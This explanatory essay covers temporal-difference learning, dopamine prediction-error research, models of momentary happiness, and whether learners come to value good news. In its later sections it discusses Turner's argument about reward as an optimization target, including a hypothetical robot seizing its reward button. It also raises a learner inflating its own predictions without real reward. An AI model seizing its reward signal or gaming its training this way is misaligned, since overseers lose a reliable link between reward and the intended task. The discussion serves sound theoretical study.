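# Why learning systems driven by predicted value come to prefer good news

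## How a learner predicts reward and registers a change in its prediction

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from reward. The term refers to both a family of computer algorithms and a theory of how animals learn, which developed together. Many reinforcement learners continually predict how much reward lies ahead and learn from each change in that prediction. Parts of the mammalian brain seem to work in much the same way.

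A woman opens a letter saying that she has won a prize and that the money will come in a month. She is pleased at once, although she has nothing to spend yet. When the money arrives she may feel little, because she has counted on it for weeks. A learner driven by changes in its predictions shows the same pattern. The letter triggers the signal that an unexpected prize would have triggered, and the prize, by then fully expected, triggers none. If this signal shapes behaviour, the learner might come to seek such letters for their own sake, or find a way to raise its predictions with no prize behind them. Whether this happens depends on what the signal is and what it does.

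### Reward, value and prediction error

*Reward* is the quantity that training pushes a learner to collect. It comes moment by moment, as points in a video game or drops of juice for a thirsty monkey. The designer of an artificial system picks its reward. For animals, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) uses the word for the positive worth that an animal assigns to an object, an act or a state of its own body. This worth varies with the animal's condition.

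*Value* is the learner's prediction of all the reward still to come from its present situation. Later rewards usually count for less, which is called discounting:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away adds 8.1 to the value. Animals and people treat distant rewards as worth less, and discounting also keeps the sum finite, as Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*. The formula gives the value a perfect predictor would reach, but an actual learner has only an estimate, which it has to improve.

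The obvious way to test the estimate is to wait until all the reward has come in and then compare. That may take a long time, and the learner would have to remember every prediction it made along the way. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a shortcut in the early 1980s, temporal-difference learning. If the values are right, then the value now should equal, on average, the reward that comes now plus the discounted value of the next moment. The amount by which this fails is the *prediction error*, also called the temporal-difference error and written δ (delta):

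δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The learner then corrects its old estimate by some fraction of the error:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single error moves the estimate. On the day the letter arrives, the reward r is zero, but the error is still positive because V(next) has jumped.

Older theories had no such term. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 rule, the learner compares prediction with outcome once, at the end of a trial. *Dialogues on prediction errors* (Niv and Schoenbaum, 2008) explains the difference with a bottle of wine. A drinker reads the label and is 99% sure the wine will be superb, then notices that the cork is dry and crumbling, and drops to 30%. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule there is no error until the drinker tastes the wine, whereas the temporal-difference error is already strongly negative when the drinker notices the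 cork. The cork is bad news because it lowers the predicted value, and *good news* is information that raises it, whether or not any reward has arrived.

Engineers often build such a learner in parts. The *critic* predicts value, using the update rule above. The *actor* chooses actions, and the critic's errors train it. A positive error after an action makes the actor more likely to repeat it in that situation, and a negative error makes it less likely. Some learners also have a *world model*, which predicts what will happen. DreamerV3, an agent introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), has all of these parts. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two separate learning loops inside it. In one, the world model learns how the environment behaves, and in the other, the actor and critic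 learn to collect reward. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the actor and critic learn purely from sequences that the world model generates. DreamerV3's world model also predicts the immediate reward, but the critic predicts the long-run total.

Another of Niv and Schoenbaum's drink examples shows why the split is useful. Someone reads a wine label, watches a cold, frothy, pale liquid go into the glass, and tastes beer. A world model that predicted wine would have been badly wrong. But if the beer is exactly as good as the wine would have been, and comes just as soon, the critic's prediction was right and δ is zero throughout, because the temporal-difference error registers only how good things are going to be.

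### A tone, a pause and some juice

A numerical example shows how the error changes over time. In it, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. A tone sounds for one step, a silent pause lasts one more, and the learner gets juice worth 10 as the pause ends. Tones come rarely and without warning, so the value of waiting for one is held at zero. The critic also starts with a value of zero for both the tone and the pause.

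On the first trial, only the juice produces an error, 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of the pause rises by half of that, to 5. On the second trial, the change from tone to pause produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the value of the tone to 2.25. The error at the juice falls to 5. On the third trial, the start of the tone produces an error for the first time, 0.9 × 2.25, or about 2.

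| Trial | Error as the tone starts | Error as the pause starts | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| After many | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

In the end the critic values the pause at 10 and the tone at 9, and all of the error occurs at the start of the tone. If the juice then fails to come, the error at the moment it was due is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, even though nothing has happened at that moment.

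If the learner now gets a lever that switches on the tone, the first press produces an error of 8.1 on a step where the reward is zero, and the actor becomes more likely to press again. The juice comes two steps later with an error of zero and teaches the actor nothing. The press is therefore reinforced by the news that juice is coming. Psychologists call a signal that acts like a reward in this way a *conditioned reinforcer*. It helps the actor learn immediately which action was useful, and so far it causes no problem, because the juice does follow the tone.

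The effect spreads to cues that have never preceded juice. Suppose a light comes on just before the tone, and from then on the experimenter withholds the juice. On the first such trial the tone still produces an error of 8.1, which raises the light's value from 0 to about 4 although no reward has arrived. The missing juice then produces an error of −10, but this lowers only the value of the pause at first and affects the earlier cues on later trials. With these settings, the light's value rises again on the second trial, stays the same on the third and starts to fall on the fourth. This kind of learning, called second-order conditioning, has been known since Pavlov, and Niv and Schoenbaum use it to explain why money is motivating.

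### The monkey recordings

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain neurons in the midbrain release over wide areas of the brain. Through the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his coworkers recorded the firing of single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. When a monkey got an unexpected drop of fruit juice, the neurons fired a short burst. In one task, the monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. After several days of training, the neurons fired when the light appeared and no longer fired a burst when the juice came. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate when the juice would have come. The drop came more than a second after the light, with no stimulus in between to prompt it.

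These responses in living cells match the last line of the table and the case of the omitted juice. Schultz and colleagues reported them in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded. Puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not produce the same bursts. The group also ran a temporal-difference model on a task where reward came 20 steps after a cue, and the model's error matched the neurons' firing as learning progressed. The model also implied that with several cues in a row, the burst should move to the earliest reliable one. They proposed that these neurons send a signal like δ to the regions that form predictions and choose actions, which is now known as the dopamine prediction-error hypothesis.

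Later recordings showed that the burst at a cue grows with the reward's probability and size. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the neurons do not distinguish between the two when the expected value is the same. In a task with many steps, *Updating dopamine reward signals* found that firing quantitatively followed the temporal-difference error, with each response reflecting the sum of several future rewards minus the earlier prediction of them. A human counterpart, an electrical response at the scalp called the reward positivity, moves from feedback to cues as people learn, according to *The Reward Positivity Tracks Positive Reward Prediction Errors From Feedback to Cues*.

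To test whether the bursts cause learning, which their timing alone cannot show, experimenters had to produce them artificially. They used an effect called blocking, in which a rat that already expects food after one cue learns nothing about a second cue added alongside it. The food is no surprise, so δ in the formula is zero. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) highlights an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons in this situation. The rats then learned about the added cue. Bech and colleagues report that mice will also press a lever to have their own dopamine neurons stimulated, and that some keep pressing when each press also brings a foot shock.

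Even in simple tasks, dopamine activity doesn't match δ exactly. In mice, the burst at a fully predicted reward usually shrinks without vanishing, perhaps because mice judge time less precisely or had less training. The dips are a bigger problem for reading dopamine as δ. Dopamine neurons fire only 3 to 8 times a second at rest, so their firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, worked through the effects of this asymmetry when rewards come only some of the time. If nothing compensated for it, good and bad news that cancelled out in value would not cancel out in dopamine. The length of the pause in firing may well compensate, since there is evidence that it reflects the size of a negative error.

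### What the rivals would change

We know that an artificial learner of this type computes δ, because a programmer wrote it into the code. The hypothesis that dopamine signals δ in the brain is under more pressure than at any time since 1997. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), several of whom have long defended the hypothesis, call its original form "probably too simple" in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but in the same article they expect the field either to improve the framework greatly or to drop it.

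Much of this dispute does not affect the argument about news, which requires only that information that raises expected reward sets off a burst, and that the burst strengthens whatever came just before. Not every dopamine neuron has to behave this way, and many do not. Some that project to the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, carry prediction errors that teach fear. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2025) found in *Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit* that mice can learn that a cue means reward without these neurons. Dopamine in the same region also carries prediction errors about the animal's own movements. According to *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, these errors reinforce repetition whatever the outcome, but cannot support learning from reward by themselves. The pattern from the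 monkey experiments is clearest in the pathway to the nucleus accumbens, at the base of the striatum, and the argument requires only one such pathway.

The timing of the shift fits the theory less well. In the table, the error at the tone grows as the error at the juice shrinks. But in the mice studied in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, the response to predicted reward fell within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks to build. This suggests that a separate mechanism produces the cue response, which is the one that matters for news. After training, both responses still match the theory.

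Dopamine also responds to surprises that have nothing to do with value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) measured dopamine release in rats that were learning which neutral cue followed which, before any reward was introduced. Release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward. This suggests that a surprise no better or worse than what was expected, like the beer in the wine glass, would produce a signal too. That weakens the argument that learning from dopamine leads to a preference for good news. If part of the burst at a letter is surprise at its contents, then learning from such bursts would encourage seeking surprises in general, and favor pleasant ones less strongly. Some preference for pleasant surprises would remain, because release also tracked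 errors in predicting reward.

This account would be seriously weakened if dopamine did not pass value back to earlier cues. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) defend more or less this position in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. "Model-free" describes learning that stores only how good a situation is, as the critic above does. If a dopamine burst instead teaches the animal which events follow which, the light in the worked example becomes associated with the tone but gains no value of its own, and the account no longer explains how a signal becomes reward-like. Newer evidence leans the other way. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss a study which found that dopamine drives learning by creating a reward prediction error, and not simply by making the reward seem better than it is. The dispute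 is probably still open.

In the most radical alternative, the animal learns by looking back from an event to its causes. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* describes such a model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). When a meaningful event such as a reward occurs, the animal compares how often a cue came before the reward with how often the cue occurs anyway. The animal doesn't need to keep a running forecast of reward.

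*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking result in favor of the backward-looking model. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then got sugar water. They needed an average of 94 trials to learn the connection when trials were a minute apart, but only 8.8 when trials were ten minutes apart, so the total time to learn was about the same. This rule follows from the backward-looking model, while temporal-difference models leave α free and give no reason to expect it. But the result is about how fast the response to the cue appears. In both groups, the tone came to trigger dopamine release, and this happened before the mice began licking in anticipation.

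*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) tested the two accounts more directly. Mice learned that water followed one odour three times out of four. Some then began to get extra water between those trials without warning, while others got the same extra water after a second odour. In both groups, water still followed the first odour as often as before, and the share of all rewards that came after that odour fell equally. Yet licking and dopamine at the first odour dropped sharply only in the group that got the extra water without warning. In the other group, licking held steady and dopamine fell much less.

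Temporal-difference learning explains this neatly. Unannounced water makes waiting itself valuable, so δ at the odour, which measures the jump from the value of waiting, is smaller. In the worked example, if the wait were worth 3 instead of nothing, the error at the tone would fall from 8.1 to 5.1. However, the simplest version of the model, which doesn't track the time between trials, failed, and the model needed a suitable description of that interval. A defender of ANCCR could fairly criticise this flexibility, but neural networks that Qian and colleagues trained by temporal differences developed a similar description unaided. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) interprets the result as reaffirming the prediction-error account. In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests that mice may group odours that precede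 the same water, and that the grouped association protects the original one as long as some odour comes before every reward.

If the backward-looking account proved correct, the argument from δ would lose its basis in the brain, but its conclusion might still hold. A cue that reliably comes before reward might itself come to count as a meaningful event, and the animal would then learn what leads to good news through a different mechanism.

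In the standard theory, the dopamine burst revises predictions and so affects only later behaviour. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data from these mice and found that the animals licked more on trials when the odour released more dopamine. The correlation averaged 0.33 across 14 mice on the last day of training, when they had little left to learn. Dopamine peaks between trials, with no cue, also tended to precede extra licking, except in the mice whose additional water came with its own odour. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues conclude that dopamine acts on behaviour directly as well as through learning, which makes it harder to treat the error as only a learning signal that the animal neither wants nor feels.

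## Whether a positive prediction error is wanted, felt or only used for learning

People often call a signal that trains behaviour "rewarding", by which they may mean that it strengthens whatever the learner did just before it, that the learner feels it as pleasant, or that the learner has it as a goal and plans how to get more. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because the actor and critic described above strengthen actions with a few lines of arithmetic that don't refer to a feeling. The second doesn't guarantee the third either, since a person can enjoy a joke overheard on a bus without planning to overhear another.

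Strengthening is enough to produce a habit of opening letters. A learner would need something more like a goal to work out new ways of getting letters or to start writing them to itself.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons directly

There is good evidence that positive prediction errors strengthen behavior. When something turns out better than expected, dopamine neurons fire faster for about 200 milliseconds. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (*Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, 2012) imitated this burst in mice with a pulse of light and found that it was enough to reinforce an action. Bech and colleagues report that mice also spend more time in the part of a chamber where they get such stimulation. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys saw one picture followed by juice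 and stimulation, and another followed by juice alone. They came to prefer the first picture within 20 to 25 repetitions.

Natural dopamine bursts also drive learning when an animal has received only news of a reward. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes an experiment by Maes and colleagues, who taught rats that a tone meant food and then played the tone after a light. In some rats, they silenced the dopamine neurons just as the light ended and the tone began. Those rats later responded less to the light. This experiment is the closest of these to the case of the letter.

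None of this shows whether artificial stimulation acts as a reward, like a drop of juice, or as a prediction error fed straight into the learning process. If it acts as a reward, the animal should stop learning from it once it is fully expected, because a fully expected reward produces no prediction error. If it acts as the error itself, learning should continue however familiar the stimulation becomes.

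In *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error* (2022), Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues tested whether dopamine stimulation acts as extra reward or as a prediction error, using a variant of Steinberg and colleagues' blocking experiment. Rats learned that a light meant food, and each food delivery came with stimulation of their dopamine neurons. The researchers then added a sound to the light and kept the food and stimulation the same. If the stimulation were just extra reward, the rats would have expected it by now and ignored the sound. Instead they learned about it as well as about an unblocked control sound. Three comparison groups, which got no effective stimulation or got it at other times, showed ordinary blocking. Usypchuk and colleagues conclude that the debate is settled in favour of prediction error.

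That is probably too strong. Suppose the food is worth 10 and the stimulation adds a fixed 5 to the error. The error at the food is then 10 + 5 − V, and the value V rises until it reaches 15, where the error is zero. From then on the stimulation acts exactly like a reward worth 5, and the rat should ignore the new sound. To produce the result Usypchuk and colleagues found, the stimulation has to keep the error above zero whatever the rat expects. It may have done so, because each round was a two-second train of light pulses, about ten times as long as a natural burst.

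Gentler stimulation gives a different result. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, experimenters gave mice an odour, followed by stimulation matched to their dopamine response to a drop of water. With training, the odour began to trigger dopamine release, the response to the stimulation shrank, and dopamine dipped when the stimulation didn't come. The mice had learned to predict the stimulation as they would water. Learners apparently soon come to predict an artificial error if it is about the size of a natural one.

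A prediction error can also strengthen an action without giving the animal a goal. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) stimulated rats' dopamine neurons for a second at a time. One group got 20 pulses a second, close to a natural prediction error, and the other got 50, well above the natural range. Each rat could press one lever for stimulation and another for sugar pellets. At first every press earned a reward, but later a reward took five presses on average, and then ten. The 50-pulse rats worked about as hard for stimulation as for sugar. The 20-pulse rats kept working for sugar, but their pressing for stimulation did not keep up.

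The experimenters then tested whether the rats had the stimulation in mind as a particular outcome. They played two sounds, one that had earlier come before stimulation and one that had come before sugar, while neither lever delivered a reward. The sugar sound made both groups press the sugar lever more. The stimulation sound made the 50-pulse rats press the stimulation lever more but had no reliable effect on the 20-pulse rats.

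Yet 20 pulses a second was enough to overcome blocking in nine other rats, so that they learned about the new cue. When the experimenters then put some of these rats off the food by making them ill, those rats responded less to the new cue, so the stimulation had taught them which food was coming. The main groups were small, with six and five rats, although the 20-pulse result held up in a second cohort. The 20-pulse rats would also poke their noses into a hole at a very high rate as long as every poke delivered stimulation. A burst of natural strength seems to be enough to make a rat repeat something easy, but not to make it work hard for the burst itself.

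### Happiness in a gambling game

Rats can't report how a burst feels, but people can, and some theorists expect their reports to follow the prediction error closely. Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, argues that joy is a positive temporal-difference error and distress a negative one, and that hope and fear are the same errors arising in imagination. When a mother sees her son looking into a ravine and imagines him falling, her fear, in his theory, is the drop in value she computes as she imagines it.

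The best-known test used small gambles. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned the brains of 26 people while each made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely results. Every two or three trials, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment. On average they began with £20 and finished with £28.51, but they were no happier at the end than at the start. What did predict their ratings was this formula:

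Happiness = w₀ + w₁ Σ λᵏ CR + w₂ Σ λᵏ EV + w₃ Σ λᵏ RPE

Each sum runs over past trials, and k is how many trials ago each one took place. CR is the certain reward, if the person took it. EV is the average payoff of a chosen gamble, and RPE is the result of the gamble minus that average. The forgetting factor λ was 0.61 for the average person, so a win five trials back had 8% of the effect of a win just now.

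The fitted weights were 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction errors, on a scale adjusted for how much each person's ratings varied. If someone gambles on winning £2 or nothing and gets nothing, the expected value was 1 and the prediction error is −1, so happiness falls by 0.45. If the gamble was between losing £2 and nothing, getting nothing raises happiness by 0.45. Rutledge and colleagues infer that airline passengers who hear that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, and then that the delay will be one hour, should end up happier than if they had heard nothing. With the weights above, if each hour of delay counts as losing £1, the first announcement lowers happiness by 1.05 and the second raises it by 1.6.

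Another experiment is more relevant to the question about news. Its 21 participants did not find out at the time whether they had won half of the gambles they chose. Even then, choosing a gamble with a good average payoff made them happier.

Rutledge and colleagues also put a shorter version into a phone game, where 18,420 unpaid players gave over 200,000 ratings. They split the players into 92 sets of 200. All three weights were positive in every set, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value in all but one.

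The phone data fit other explanations almost as well as the idea that people feel prediction errors, so these results support that idea less strongly than they seem to. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose defining a learner's happiness as its temporal-difference error, and they leave aside whether the learner experiences anything. They split the error into payout, the reward received minus the reward expected, and good news, the change in expected future reward. In their example, a plane passenger has just been handed a free drink when she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

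Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the 17,658 phone players whose ratings had varied. The average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56 for prediction error, 0.59 for a running total of rewards weighted toward recent ones, and 0.60 for the original formula. When they counted losses more heavily than gains, the correlation for prediction error also rose to 0.60.

The game was poorly suited to showing a difference. The average trial was worth 5.5 points, but a player could gain or lose as many as 220 on a single trial. If a player expects close to nothing, reward minus expectation is nearly equal to reward. The comparison was also uneven, because the original formula had three weights fitted to human data, while Daswani and Leike had derived theirs in advance. Players also learned little from one trial about later ones, so the data hardly test whether people feel good news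 about the future.

Later studies have not settled this. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, mostly confirmed the 2014 results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern of weights in all its gambling experiments. People with more symptoms specific to depression reacted less to prediction errors, and those with more symptoms specific to anxiety reacted more, although both links were weak.

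Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, tried to separate reward from learning. In their task, 75 people bet on races between two cars. The prize for each car was shown on the screen and changed at random, but players had to learn from experience which car won more often. They considered both the prizes and the odds when they chose. Their happiness, though, followed errors in predicting *whether* the car would win, and the size of the prize made little difference. So the feeling did not match the quantity that a critic computes, which would count a large prize for more than a small one. It may have matched what the players had to learn, since they could use wins, but not prize sizes, to work out which car to back in later races. But people may also just like winning, since a simple tally of recent wins and losses fitted their happiness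 about as well.

*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the prediction-error view. Across a lottery, a quiz and a set of puzzles, the best model of mood used outcomes and had no term for people's expectations. Mood also correlated less with prediction errors than with outcomes. Two of the three tasks had only rough measures of expectation, such as players' confidence in their answers, which would hide some of the effect of expectation. But the lottery had an exact measure, and the same model was best there too.

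In the scanner, activity in the ventral striatum tracked rewards and expectations and predicted later happiness ratings, but Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that it mediated the effect of events on happiness. While people were considering how happy they were, their ratings correlated with activity in a different region, the right anterior insula. Giving people a drug that raises dopamine would be a more direct test, but reviewers give different accounts of the one gambling study that did this. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reports that the drug amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness. Blain and Rutledge, one of whom ran the study, describe a narrower effect, in which the drug made small rewards please people about as much as large ones. In an earlier study that Rutledge and colleagues cite, such a drug did not improve mood by itself.

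### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that dopamine drives wanting and has little to do with liking, or pleasure. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve next to food, yet they still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths. Extra dopamine makes animals pursue sweet food harder, but they show no stronger signs of enjoying it.

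If this is right, a burst at good news makes the source of the news attractive but not necessarily pleasant. That weakens the claim about feeling, though the behaviour could persist without the feeling. A person might check for messages forty times a day and enjoy almost none of it. Wanting in this sense is a momentary pull triggered by a cue, which is different from having a goal and can work against a person's plans. For example, someone who has given up smoking may feel the pull of a cigarette on seeing a lighter.

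If good news feels pleasant, whether people aim at that pleasure depends on what pleasure is, and philosophers disagree about this. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) compares two theories. On the first, pleasantness is a command about the experience itself, roughly "more of this!" If such commands drive all our decisions, everything we do is an attempt to secure experiences for ourselves. On the second, which Carruthers defends, pleasantness represents something in the world as good. Suppose a woman reads a letter saying that she has won a prize. On the first theory, her delight is a command to prolong that delight, and another such letter might do this as well as the money would. On the second, her delight represents the prize as good, and she wants the prize itself.

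Carruthers and Broekens also place pleasure at different points in the learning process. In Carruthers's account, the brain compares how pleasant an outcome is with how pleasant it expected the outcome to be, and the error is the difference. The error corrects how good things will seem next time, and need not be pleasant itself.

### Whether learners aim at what trains them

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, makes the best-known argument against treating a training signal as a goal. The essay is about reward, but its reasoning also applies to prediction errors. In its example, someone goes out for pizza with friends, takes a bite and gets a burst of reward. The burst strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "I've ordered, so I should take out my wallet". Those thoughts are about pizza,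 friends and money, so the burst doesn't strengthen any thought about reward unless the person was already having one.

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts away some trash. Eventually the robot understands that the button changes how it thinks. It could seize the button and press it all day. But training has given it an interest in trash, and it can foresee that pressing the button itself would make it stop tidying up, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner defines a true reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

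The argument has limits, some of which Turner states. It covers learners that adjust their actions directly after each reward and do not plan with a world model. A learner that found the button before it understood anything would get hooked on it, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the learner does understand. People are hard to fit to the argument, because Turner suspects that most of us, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Turner has since accepted that language models start this kind of training with some idea of what reward is, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen.

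*When is reward ever the optimization target* records a blunter reply from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is convincing for learners that plan. A program that looks ahead with a world model and picks the plan with the most predicted reward is aiming at reward in the ordinary sense, and people do at least some planning of this kind.

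But aiming at reward is different from aiming at prediction errors. A planner that adds up future reward counts the juice once, when it comes, and adds nothing for the tone that announces it. It would have no preference between juice with a tone and the same juice at the same time without one, unless the tone helped it to act. Daswani and Leike make the related point that an agent which explicitly tries to maximise its own happiness, in their sense, is no longer a reinforcement learner. So even if Gwern is right about reward, a planner would have no reason to seek good news for its own sake.

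The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that shapes the agent. Once a system's training stops, it still pursues those states, but the measure no longer shapes it. Animals and people never stop learning, so prediction errors keep changing what they pursue. This is another way they can come to value news. On Turner's account, a learner comes to care about whatever it was thinking about when the signal arrived, and the signal often arrives with a letter, a tone or a test result. Someone who has opened many welcome letters could come to care about letters, much as the diner cares about pizza, without ever wanting a prediction error.

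## Why accurate predictions leave nothing to gain from news on average

If a learner comes to care about good news and goes looking for it, how much it finds depends on how accurate its predictions already are. Suppose someone has an even chance of winning a prize worth 10. Before the letter with the result arrives, the correct prediction is 5. The letter is equally likely to raise that prediction to 10 or lower it to 0, so the average change is zero. The average is still zero when the chance of winning is higher. At 90%, the correct prediction is 9, and the letter raises it by 1 nine times in ten and lowers it by 9 one time in ten.

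Predictions are *calibrated* if they are right on average, given what the learner knows. A calibrated learner's predictions already account for the good news it is likely to get, so it cannot expect news to raise them on average. This depends on a few conditions, and a learner that doesn't meet one of them may have something to gain from news or from false hope.

### Payout, good news and luck

Daswani and Leike make the point exact with their split of the prediction error into payout and good news. If a learner's predictions are consistent, V(now) = E[r] + γE[V(next)], where E is the learner's own average over what might happen. Putting this into the formula for the error gives

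δ = (r − E[r]) + γ(V(next) − E[V(next)])

The first bracket is the payout and the second is the good news. The prize letter brings good news and no payout.

A reward can itself be bad news. In one example, a volunteer in a drug trial gets an injection every morning without knowing whether it contains the drug or a placebo. The drug gives intense pleasure that grows with each injection, but it harms quality of life in the long run. The pleasure is a reward, but it is also evidence that she is getting the drug, so she is unhappy overall.

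A prediction error can be positive for two reasons, which Daswani and Leike call luck and pessimism. Luck is the amount by which the outcome beats the true average, and pessimism is the amount by which the true average beats the learner's expectation. If the draw is worth 5 on average and an entrant expects 3, winning 10 produces an error of 7, of which 5 is luck and 2 is pessimism. Luck averages zero, and a learner with correct values has no pessimism, so its expected error is zero in every situation. Daswani and Leike prove this as a theorem. In a world without chance there is no luck either, so a learner with correct values makes no errors at all.

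The theorem assumes that the learner predicts the results of what it will actually do. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, instead learn the value of always taking the best action, even though they sometimes act randomly to explore. Daswani and Leike prove that such a learner, once its values are correct, has an average error of zero or less, because its random actions can turn out worse than the best ones it assumes.

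A learner that expects very little can have a positive error on every step, which the theorem rules out for accurate predictions. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, γ is 0.9, and the learner fixes its value at −100 everywhere, though even the worst possible future is worth 0. The error on each step is then r − 90 + 100, or r + 10, which is always positive. Daswani and Leike point out that this agent would not act sensibly. It gives every situation the same value, so it cannot tell which ones lead to reward later.

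Milder pessimism can backfire too. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to move to a place where it can collect 2 on every step. If it expects slightly less than 0 from moving, it never moves, and its errors stay at zero. If it expects slightly more than 0, it moves and has one error of about −1, followed by errors of about 2 that shrink only as it learns.

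### Adding up the errors

Real learners rarely have correct values, so the theorem does not cover them. A second result does, because it holds for any values, right or wrong, as long as they stay fixed. It concerns the sum of all the errors over time, with later ones discounted by γ like rewards. If we number the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on, the sum is

(r₀ + γV₁ − V₀) + γ(r₁ + γV₂ − V₁) + γ²(r₂ + γV₃ − V₂) + …

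The first error adds γV₁ and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²V₂ and the third subtracts that. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because the middle terms collapse and leave only

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V₀

The errors add up to the total discounted reward minus the starting value. If the sum stops after n steps, it also includes +γⁿVₙ, because no later error subtracts the value added by the last one. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) write out this algebra in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, where they derive a method for training an actor and use it to teach simulated robots to run.

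In the tone-and-juice example from the first section, the discounted errors add up to 8.1 on every trial, which is what 10 units of juice are worth two steps in advance. This total stayed the same as the critic learned and the error moved from the juice to the tone. On the first trial, the only error was 10 at the juice, and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. On the fourth trial, the errors were 4.05 at the tone, 3.375 at the pause and 1.25 at the juice. Discounted by 1, 0.9 and 0.81, they come to 4.05 + 3.04 + 1.01 = 8.1.

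The learner's later actions cannot change V₀, so the actions that produce the largest sum of errors are the ones that produce the most discounted reward. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, studies an agent that pursues this sum and shows that its average equals the true value minus the estimated value. If the estimate is fixed, the agent chooses the same actions as an ordinary reinforcement learner. This qualifies Daswani and Leike's remark that an agent maximising its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner.

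The starting value does matter to an agent that can choose where to start. Gershman's agent picks its own goals and prefers those whose value it has underestimated. Once it can predict a goal perfectly, its prediction errors sum to zero and the goal loses its appeal. Gershman suggests this is why people who have solved a maze rarely want to walk the same route again. He also argues that such an agent would struggle to gain by deceiving itself, because if it made everything rewarding, it would come to expect reward everywhere and have no positive errors left.

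The same arithmetic applies to the agent that fixes its value at −100. The extra 10 on each step adds up to 100 after discounting, which is the −V₀ term. The agent gets this 100 whatever it does, so the extra reward doesn't affect which actions are best.

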